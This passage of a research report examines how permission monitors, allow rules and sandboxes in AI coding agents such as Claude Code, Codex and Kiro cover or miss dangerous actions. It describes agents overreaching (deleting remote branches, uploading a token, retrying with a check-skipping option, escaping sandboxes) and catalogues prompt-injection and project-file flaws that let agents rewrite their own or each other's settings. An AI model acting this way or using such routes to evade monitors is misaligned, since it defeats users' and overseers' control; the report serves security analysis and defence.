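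Codex's routing would send 2,111 of the calls (53%) to review, compared with 7% in OpenAI's snapshot. The difference is presumably because a replay of old calls cannot show which commands would have stayed inside a working sandbox. The dataset's documentation warns against treating its rates as typical, since a few dozen heavy users produced most of the calls.

### Unreviewed actions inside and outside the sandbox

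The formula treats all unreviewed dangerous actions alike, but the sandbox makes a large difference to how much damage they can do.

Suppose a project's tests contain a mistake that deletes the wrong files, and the agent runs `npm test` without review inside the default sandbox of OpenAI's Codex. The sandbox also restricts the tests, so they cannot delete files outside the workspace or send anything over the network. They could still delete files in the workspace, including work the user has not saved to version control.

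Now suppose the user has an allow rule for `npm test`, so the command runs outside the sandbox. The monitor again reviews nothing, but the tests can now use the network and delete anything the user's account can delete. The sandbox would keep the damage small if the user had misjudged the command, but without it, safety depends entirely on the user's judgment.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex limits what a rule can approve. When the agent joins several simple commands, Codex checks each one separately and applies the strictest result, so a rule for `npm test` does not also approve an unrelated command joined to it. Codex treats more complicated scripts as a single shell command, which an ordinary rule for one program would not match. Neither check controls what the tests do once they start.

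In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default, so a command that an allow rule exempts from review normally runs with the user's full access. Turning the sandbox on limits the damage such a command can do and restores some review. Claude Code sends network requests from the sandbox to the monitor, which should be able to refuse a connection even if it did not review the command that made the request.

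A sandbox cannot fully replace review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review would never check its actions. The agent can also write faulty code there that someone later deploys. These problems call for reviewing the code or the whole session, because each action may look harmless on its own.

### An independent test of auto mode

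One published study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides measured numbers for the formula. It tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact limits were not. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. They varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and whether they involved a high-risk system, such as production.

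Every request came with a fixed list of the targets that the user had authorised. For example, if the user asked the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, the agent was allowed to cancel that user's job for that ticket but nobody else's. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. Ji and colleagues ran each request once and collected 253 actions that changed something. Another model compared these actions with the lists, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

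| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 142 | 111 |
| Reached the monitor | 91 (64%) | 69 (62%) |
| Blocked by the monitor | 27 (30% of those reviewed) | 22 (32% of those reviewed) |
| Blocked, as a share of the total | 19% | 20% |

In the first column, the formula multiplies 64% coverage by 30% recall to get 19%. The other 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the monitor. All of them were file edits inside the project directory, and Anthropic exempts such edits from review.

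Low recall let through more unauthorised actions than missing coverage did. Of the 115 that ran, the monitor had reviewed and approved 64, and the other 51 had skipped review. If it had also reviewed the edits, with the same recall, it would have caught about 42 unauthorised actions instead of 27. The monitor was also about as likely to block an authorised action as an unauthorised one, although the agent's retries of blocked restart commands inflated the number of false alarms.

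The exemption did little to separate unauthorised actions from authorised ones. It removed 36% of the unauthorised actions and 38% of the authorised ones from review, so catches and false alarms fell by about the same proportion. The study does not show how the user's own allow rules would perform, because the exemption comes from Anthropic. A rule that matches commands regardless of their targets could fail in the same way.

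Nearly all the unauthorised edits came from the tasks about deleting stored files. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it edited the project file that listed the stored objects. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used another available tool and was not trying to evade the monitor.

The test environment makes this gap look larger than it would be in many real projects. In the benchmark, removing an entry from the file counts as deleting the object, whereas editing a local list would not usually delete anything from a real storage service. The gap matters more in projects whose files control live systems, such as infrastructure configuration and data pipelines. Reviewing edits through version control may not help there if the change has already taken effect.

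Overall, the agent still completed slightly more of the tasks safely in auto mode (32.8%) than in bypass mode (29.7%). Most of the benefit came from the service restarts, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

The figures for all three monitors come from very different tests.

| Monitor | Source | Dangerous test cases | Caught | Harmless actions blocked |
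|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Anthropic | 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | Same test as above |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | 142 unauthorised actions on ambiguous tasks | 19% overall, 30% of those reviewed | 20% overall, 32% of those reviewed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Not given |
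| Auto-review, April 2026 | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overreach | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Watcher, default settings | Apollo Research | Synthetic failures of high severity | 92.9% | None of the lowest-severity calls |
| Watcher Lite | Apollo Research | The same synthetic failures | 88.4% | Under 1% |

Anthropic's March figures describe the early version of auto mode, with a monitor running on Sonnet 4.6. The 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterward. The monitor missed about nine of them, so a few different cases would have noticeably changed the miss rate. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode a month later, but deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. They say their results are not comparable with Anthropic's and do not show a flaw in its measurement.

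The August test was easier in one respect, because every dangerous command was supposed to be obvious. Anthropic placed these commands in the approval prompts of paid testers, who caught 13.6% of them, and found that auto mode would have blocked 89%. The company does not say which version of Claude Code or which monitor model it used. The rise from 83% in March therefore does not show that the monitor improved.

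Apollo Research's tests of auto mode, described in the same August announcement, provide better evidence of improvement. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

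OpenAI's figures come from a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking and depend on how the company counts. The monitor caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says many of the additional misses were not serious. The 96.1% result on another test, MonitoringBench, counts a session as caught if the monitor would refuse any action in it. Watcher's 92.9% covers only the top three levels of its ten-point severity scale, and its false alarm figure covers only the bottom three.

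A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs measured whether whole attacks succeeded, rather than whether a monitor recognised them. It used Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, both available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the monitor off, so the models themselves resisted almost all the attacks.

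With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attack attempts succeeded in Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks by about 69%, well below the 99.3% recall that OpenAI reported in April. Some of the difference may come from actions that never reached the monitor, but the attacks, models and versions also differed. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

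Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. These rates are based on what the agent did, so they can include harm from actions that skipped the monitor. They do not show what share of actions the monitor checked, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work from those who approved actions by hand.

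## How far do users widen the settings themselves?

The available counts suggest that many users have widened their settings a long way. The most complete figures are Anthropic's, which cover Claude Code in June 2026, two months before auto mode started to become the default. UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files from developers' public GitHub repositories. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on one week of interactive sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

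| What users had done | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created a shell allow rule manually | 49.5% | Active command-line users | Anthropic |
| Allowed any shell command outright | 5% | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node | Another 43% | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users | Anthropic |
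| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions | Anthropic |
| Allowed all Python commands | 14.5% | Settings files | UpGuard |
| Allowed all Node commands | 14.4% | Settings files | UpGuard |
| Started with every tool trusted | 13.4% | Interactive command-line sessions | Giri and Raina |

It is unclear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of active users or of the people who wrote a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had a rule that lets the agent run nearly anything, and almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one this broad. In the second, the figure is about 24% of active users. Anthropic adds that "that share" is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't make clear which share it means.

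Auto mode now suspends the broadest permission rules but leaves them in the file, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Giri and Raina describe no such step for Kiro's new optional monitor, which reviews only actions that no rule covers. In a week of use inside Amazon, permission rules decided about 70% of actions and the monitor reviewed the rest.

UpGuard's percentages are lower than Anthropic's, but they are percentages of files, and one developer may have many. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so those who published them may not be typical. UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files allowed every use of `rm`, the command that deletes files, and only 1.1% contained any deny rule. It warned about the 29% of files that allowed `find`, a search tool that can also delete files and start other programs. That warning is now partly out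 of date, because Claude Code no longer lets a general rule for `find` approve those uses.

Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI allow every command that begins with `python`. The paper gives no percentage. One configuration file even allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with approvals turned off. These users work at the company that makes Codex, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the whole explanation for these settings.

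### Why a rule for Python is a rule for everything

A rule that allows `git log` limits the agent to commands that show a project's history, because the word after `git` determines what the program does. A rule that allows `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files, opens network connections or starts any other tool on the machine. The user's other rules don't help much. A deny rule for a download tool, for example, won't stop a Python script that does its own downloading.

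The permission prompt gives the user little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which classifies 290 incident reports, cites a Python setup command that looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Anthropic calls interpreter rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. Its documentation warns of a similar problem with tools such as `npx` and `docker exec`, which run whatever command follows their name.

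Users have an understandable reason to write such broad rules. An agent rarely runs the same Python command twice, so a rule for one exact command would prevent almost no prompts.

### How one answer becomes a lasting rule

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the option to stop future prompts covers `npm test *`. A user who chooses it just to get past one prompt therefore also approves the command with any extra arguments. If the agent joined several commands together, one click can save up to five rules.

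Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Permission to edit files without prompts ends with the session, but a saved shell rule stays until someone removes it.

The rule also doesn't record why the user wanted it. Users can add a comment when they approve or refuse a single action, but not when they save a rule. Suppose the user was chasing a bug that needed fifty test runs in one afternoon. The bug is gone the next day, but the rule still applies six months later, when a colleague has changed the tests to use a shared database. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it came from, so a user who thinks to remove an old rule can do so easily. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

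### How closely people read the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Kiro's users approved 97.1%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would have approved nearly all of them too. As evidence that users approve prompts out of habit, Anthropic points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the approvals were careless.

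For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "after that, I stopped caring".

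Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions.

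People who review agents' code changes show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates among reviewers who had dealt with several agents rose by about 9 or 10 percentage points for three of the four agents. Better code could explain some of that rise.

### The study of 1,053 paid testers

The August test in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands also studied how much attention people paid to permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

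Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Repeated prompts may have worn them down. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly all along.

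Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so their own work was not at risk. A developer might read more carefully if their own database were at risk, but might not if they also had a deadline.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports a very different number from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. The commands and the people differed from Anthropic's, but the gap suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command but miss it when they aren't expecting one.

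The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The study supports replacing an inattentive reviewer with a monitor, but it doesn't support using allow rules, which in manual mode remove the human review without replacing it.

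### Does a stored rule express consent?

Even people who are careless about prompts have the right to decide how much risk to take on their own machines. They know which project is a throwaway experiment and which holds ten years of photographs, and they bear the loss if something goes wrong. Vendors largely accept this. Claude Code still has a bypass mode, and Giri and Raina tell Kiro's users they can still run everything without approval. On this view, a monitor should respect a user's rule even if the user wrote it carelessly.

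But a rule reflects only the choice its author had when writing it. In manual mode, that choice was whether Claude Code should keep interrupting. Without a monitor, users could not ask for fewer prompts while keeping the checks. UpGuard published its analysis in January 2026, two months before Anthropic described auto mode as a new feature, so users did not write the rules in those files to exempt anything from auto mode's monitor. Anthropic says that many users set up blanket rules "for convenience in manual-approval mode".

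Salerno and colleagues also argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and that a tool should not take them as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. One of their interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its access allowed but the user had not requested.

People seem to choose differently when they write rules deliberately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules rather than deciding in advance.

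Yan's results don't support relying on prompts, though. That group blocked less overreach than either the people who approved every action individually or an automated reviewer. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 had a participant's explicit approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The study covered everyday tasks rather than coding, but Yan's distinction between a preference and an authorisation applies to both.

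A rule is stronger evidence of consent when the user added it after the monitor was in place. If auto mode blocks a deployment command and the user responds by adding a narrow allow rule, as Anthropic recommends, the user probably wants that command to skip review. But in the settings file, this rule looks the same as one added hastily in manual mode. A monitor can safely treat both as requests for fewer prompts. It can still review the command without interrupting anyone when it approves, though the review takes time and some refusals will be mistaken.

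### When the machine belongs to an employer

An employee who allows every Python command also puts the company's code, passwords and customer data at risk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 52% of the developers worked on projects with proprietary or confidential code and 38% on projects involving production systems. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving more without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

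An employee's rule can therefore count as consent only within the limits the employer has set. Apollo Research suggests letting security teams set the hard limits and engineers configure the rest, because a command that is dangerous in production may be normal in a test environment. Employers can enforce their choice through managed settings, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

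The risk can also extend beyond the machine's owner. Nearly 20% of the files UpGuard examined allowed every `git push`, and UpGuard warns that such a rule in a personal project could let a hijacked agent reach corporate or open-source repositories that the developer can change.

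## Can the agent, or text planted in what it reads, change the settings?

In several products, the agent or text planted in what it read could change the settings, though vendors have since fixed the particular flaw in most of the documented cases. The weakness comes from the basic design, in which agents write files and their permission settings are also stored in files. An agent can use the same tool to edit source code and its settings file, unless the harness or sandbox treats the settings file differently.

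Many programs can write to their own configuration files, but their programmers decide in advance what they will write. An agent decides what to write during the session, based partly on what it reads in web pages, code comments and other people's projects.

An agent may also be able to bypass the permission settings without changing them. A project may contain files that tell an editor or a version control program to run certain commands automatically, for instance when a developer opens the folder. If an agent writes such a file, the other program may run a command that neither the harness nor a monitor has checked. Several of the best-documented flaws involve files like these. These flaws show that agents could write to sensitive files, but not that anyone widened the permission settings.

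The settings can change in four ways. The agent may change them on its own initiative to finish a task, or because of an instruction hidden in something it read. A downloaded project may come with its own settings. If two agents run on the same machine, one may edit the other's settings files.

### The agent acting on its own initiative

Changing a setting can be the quickest way past a permission prompt, so an agent might do it even when no attacker is involved. Better models don't remove this risk. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its own model kept escaping its sandbox, according to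 The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Neither account mentions a change to permission settings.

Anthropic has also published examples from its internal log of agents overreaching. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, one uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and one attempted migrations on a production database. In the example closest to a settings change, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check for that command only.

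The blog post *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* gives a more direct account. During an ordinary coding session, its author asked how to change the settings, at least temporarily, and in the same sentence mentioned a command that would give the agent full permissions. The author says the agent then decided to act on its own. But the message could be read as an instruction to run the command, so the agent may have misunderstood it. The post also cites two earlier bug reports from people who deliberately tested the permission system and found that the agent got past their restrictions. Those reports may reflect faults in how Claude Code enforced its rules at the time, rather than an agent changing them.

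One user's unverified account is weak evidence, and the companies' examples involve other kinds of limits. Past cases would also be hard to spot, because an allow rule looks the same in the file whether the user saved it or the agent wrote it.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An outsider who cannot log in to a developer's machine can still leave text where the developer's agent will read it. If the agent follows instructions in that text, it acts with the developer's access. Security researchers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

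The clearest case involves GitHub Copilot, a coding agent that runs in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Willison (2025) recounts in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a prompt injection could make Copilot edit its own settings file and turn off user approval. That one edit widened Copilot's permissions for every later action.

The official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, is much vaguer (a CVE number is the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a command injection in "GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio" that lets an attacker run code on the machine. It lists Visual Studio 2022 as an affected product but not VS Code. It also omits the approval setting, so a security team that relied on this entry would not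 learn that an attacker could switch off approvals.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025) describes a flaw in Roo Code, another agent that works inside a developer's editor. If the user had let Roo Code write files without approval, anyone able to submit prompts to it could change VS Code's settings files and cause code to run. Users who turned on automatic approval were probably thinking of source code, but the permission also covered files that control the editor.

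Roo Code's developers fixed this flaw. Two months after the first entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58372* (2025) described a similar one. VS Code can also keep settings in a separate workspace file, and Roo Code did not protect that file as it did the main settings folder. A list of protected files helps only if it is complete, and an agent's developers don't control where an editor keeps its settings.

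AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, reports a comparable problem in Kiro. Crafted instructions could make the agent's file-writing tool change files that run automatically when a developer opens a folder. AWS offered no workaround, so users had to upgrade. The notice gives no severity score, but Tenable's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

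In the Roo Code and Kiro cases, nobody had to change a permission rule. A monitor that reviews an agent's commands would not have received the harmful command, because the editor ran it. The monitor could have helped only by stopping the earlier file edit. Claude Code's auto mode normally lets edits inside the project run without review, so such an edit would be reviewed only if the file fell under an exception for sensitive files.

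The effects can also outlast the session. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory, project instructions or workspace loads again each time the agent starts. A changed setting persists in the same way, possibly for weeks after the user closed the web page that caused the change.

### Settings that arrive with a project

A downloaded repository can include its own settings file, so an attacker may not need the agent to write anything. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but this doesn't protect them if the harness acts on the folder's contents before they answer.

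Anthropic received three reports of this kind of flaw between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, a repository's settings file defined a hook, which Claude Code ran during startup, before showing the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

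INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a flaw of the same type, in which Claude Code could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust prompt. The flaw affected people who started Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The entry doesn't identify a settings file, and Anthropic's account gives no CVE numbers, so it is unclear whether it was one of the three.

A later flaw involved the permission mode itself. *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that a repository's settings file could select bypass mode, in which nearly all prompts are off. Claude Code read this setting before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, and then skipped the prompt. NVD lists the weakness as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", which would also describe a monitor whose coverage depends on a settings file that a stranger may have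 written.

Claude Code now ignores bypass mode and auto mode when they are set in either of a project's settings files, and it starts in manual mode if the file specifies bypass mode. These files can still set the other starting modes, including the one that accepts file edits in the working directory without a prompt.

AWS disclosed a similar flaw in Kiro in March 2026, with a fix in version 0.8.0. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) explains that opening a malicious project folder could run code because Kiro did not properly enforce its trust boundary. AWS told users who could not upgrade to avoid opening untrusted projects.

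Some products are designed to accept settings from someone other than the user. Docker lets the author of an agent's configuration choose a default mode in which every tool call runs without a prompt, and that mode applies unless the user overrides it. Docker advises users to review other people's configurations before running them, or to set their own minimum level of safety. A mode that the user chooses overrides the author's ask rules, and an ask rule that the user adds during a session always produces a prompt.

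A trust prompt has a similar limitation, because it leaves the decision to someone who may have just downloaded the project and know little about it. The studies of approval prompts also give little reason to expect that person to read the prompt carefully.

### One agent editing another's settings

After some vendors had stopped agents from editing their own settings, Rehberger looked at machines with more than one agent. Attackers could trick GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, for example, into changing each other's configuration. Rehberger calls this cross-agent privilege escalation. One agent "frees" another by loosening its settings, and the two can then keep widening each other's permissions.

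Willison points out that this brings back the problem vendors had solved for single agents. In September 2025, Rehberger considered the attack practical with the tools and default settings of the time. Willison describes it as a researcher's finding and doesn't mention an official vulnerability record or a real attack.

No vendor can easily fix this alone. Anthropic can stop Claude Code from editing its own settings, but cannot control what Copilot writes. Anthropic can also make Claude Code protect other products' files, and its list includes the settings folders of some editors. But a vendor can only keep such a list complete by keeping up with every other product its users might install.

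One product can also act on configuration meant for another. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from the security company Pillar, reports that Cursor used hook settings from a project's `.claude` folder, which is named for Claude Code, and that these settings could lead to commands running outside Cursor's sandbox. Protecting only Cursor's own settings folder would not have prevented this. Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0.

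### Does a sandbox prevent these changes?

Unlike permission rules, a sandbox can make a settings file read-only for every script and process the agent starts, but the sandbox has to cover the right files.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox once left a project's shared settings file unprotected if the file did not exist when the session started, although it did protect the local settings file, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25725*, an entry from Croatia's national computer security team. The sandbox still limited the commands that malicious code inside it could run, but the code could create the missing file and add hooks, which would run with the user's full access the next time Claude Code started. CERT.hr gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, while OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, gives 7.7 under a newer version of the scoring system.

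Findings Pillar published in July 2026 suggest that this problem is common. Cohen and colleagues tested Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini command-line agent and Antigravity, Google's editor with a built-in agent. They found that the agent almost never had to break the sandbox itself, because it could write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

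| Product | What went wrong | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed anything that its block list did not cover. | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor and the Gemini agent | A background service outside the sandbox accepted work from agents inside it. | Fixed |
| Cursor | An editor extension outside the sandbox ran a program that the agent could change. | Fixed |
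| Cursor | The sandbox's rules missed some version control files. | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A list of safe commands judged a command by its name and ignored its arguments. | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project led to commands outside the sandbox. | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written. | Google lowered the severity |

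Several of these flaws involve configuration files, but Cohen and colleagues do not describe any of them as a change to the agent's allow, ask or deny rules. The flaws are better evidence about the limits of sandboxes than about widened permissions.

Google considered both Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web reports that Google did not patch the flaws. Pillar responds that trusting a bad repository is an everyday risk for people who use these agents. Pillar has an interest in making this argument because it sells software that addresses the problem, but developers do routinely download code from people they don't know.

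Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs commands inside a virtual machine. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), the security company Armadin found a way to gain full administrator rights inside the Windows version's virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer.

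Anthropic's argument is reasonable for an attack from outside, since someone who can run code on the computer can usually reach the user's files without Cowork. The finding matters more to a company that relies on the virtual machine's network limits to contain whatever runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that ordinary security software on the computer cannot inspect the inside of the virtual machine, so the company may not notice if those limits disappear. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

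A second company, Accomplish AI, reported that an agent could escape Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac and reach files on the computer itself. According to Techzine, the attack relied on a Linux flaw for which a patch appeared in mid-June. Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and issued no specific patch. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, so the route through a local virtual machine exists only if someone chooses to run Cowork locally.

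A sandbox helps most when nothing inside it can loosen its limits and no program outside it trusts files written inside. Claude Code's sandbox does not fully meet the first condition. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and Anthropic notes that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get that process to run a command without it. In the original Cowork, nothing could grant such an exception because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside so that Cowork would keep working if the virtual machine failed to start. Code the agent executes still runs inside, and Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

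### What a changed setting would do to a monitor

All these cases concern agents' settings and sandboxes. None of the vulnerability descriptions mentions a monitor, and in the Copilot case the missing check was a person's approval. Any effect on a monitor that inherits the settings is an inference from how the products work.

The inference is strongest for the flaw that let a repository start Claude Code in bypass mode. Auto mode's monitor runs only when auto mode is on, or in planning sessions that use it, so a session in bypass mode would have no such monitor. An added allow rule would have a smaller effect, because auto mode suspends the very broad allow rules it recognises. Anthropic's warning about broad rules concerns those that users wrote for convenience, not those that an attacker or an agent added.

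In Codex, a change to the sandbox mode, approval policy or command rules could reduce the coverage of both OpenAI's monitor and Watcher. In Claude Code, Watcher doesn't inherit its coverage from the agent's permission settings, but its hooks are stored in the user's settings file, so an edit to that file could still affect its coverage.

Wrongly approving a settings edit can also do more harm than wrongly approving an ordinary command. If a monitor wrongly approves a file deletion, the user loses that file, but a wrongly approved allow rule may keep later matching commands from reaching the monitor, which would then have no chance to stop them.

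### What vendors have fixed

The documented fixes close specific flaws and protect only users who have installed them. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, but scores from versions 3 and 4 of the scoring system are not directly comparable.

| Record | What could change or run, and who could cause it | Severity | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | Copilot's approval setting, through planted instructions | 7.8 (v3) | Visual Studio 2022, 17.14.12 | INCIBE; Willison for the setting |
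| CVE-2025-53536 | VS Code settings files, by anyone able to prompt the agent | 8.1 (v3) | Roo Code 3.22.6 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2025-58372 | VS Code workspace files, by anyone able to influence prompts | 8.1 (v3) | Roo Code 3.26.0 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Project code before the trust prompt, by the project's author | 8.7 (v4) | Claude Code 1.0.111 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-25725 | A missing project settings file, by code inside the sandbox | 10.0 (v3), 7.7 (v4) | Claude Code 2.1.2 | CERT.hr, OSV |
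| CVE-2026-33068 | The starting permission mode, by the repository's author | 7.7 (v4) | Claude Code 2.1.53 | NVD |
| CVE-2026-4295 | Code in a project folder, by the project's author | Not given | Kiro 0.8.0 | AWS |
| CVE-2026-10591 | Files that run automatically, through crafted instructions | 8.8 (v3) | Kiro 0.11 | AWS, Tenable |

The harness enforces some protections as fixed rules. Claude Code waits for the trust prompt before it uses a project's configuration, and a project cannot select bypass mode. No one can switch a running session to bypass mode unless the user made that mode available when starting Claude Code. These protections do not depend on a model's judgement, although they can still contain bugs.

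### What vendors have only made harder

Prompt injection remains possible, so an agent may still try to change its settings. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

Claude Code's main defence against such edits is a list of protected paths. The list covers its own settings folder, the local copy of an organisation's managed settings, the settings folders of editors such as VS Code, configuration files for version control and package managers, and the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. Claude Code checks this list before it reads the allow rules in the settings files, so a rule that allows edits to the settings folder does not override the protection.

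What happens next depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt, which can include an option to allow all edits to the settings folder for the rest of the session. In auto mode, the monitor decides whether to allow the edit. Users can also start Claude Code in a restricted mode, in which the monitor cannot approve edits to protected paths. Another setting stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing settings files in any permission mode.

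Anthropic has also extended the monitor's default rule against an agent changing its own permissions so that it covers less direct methods. The monitor should block an agent that tries to operate Claude Code's interface, or that starts another agent without approvals or a sandbox. It also does not trust a remote repository address added during the session, so an agent cannot expand the monitor's list of trusted destinations by adding one.

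These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a model has to recognise each attempt. As Anthropic puts it, "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". The protection disappears in bypass mode, where Claude Code lets the agent write immediately to protected paths, including its own settings files.

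## What does computer security theory say about a guard that takes its rules from the program it guards?

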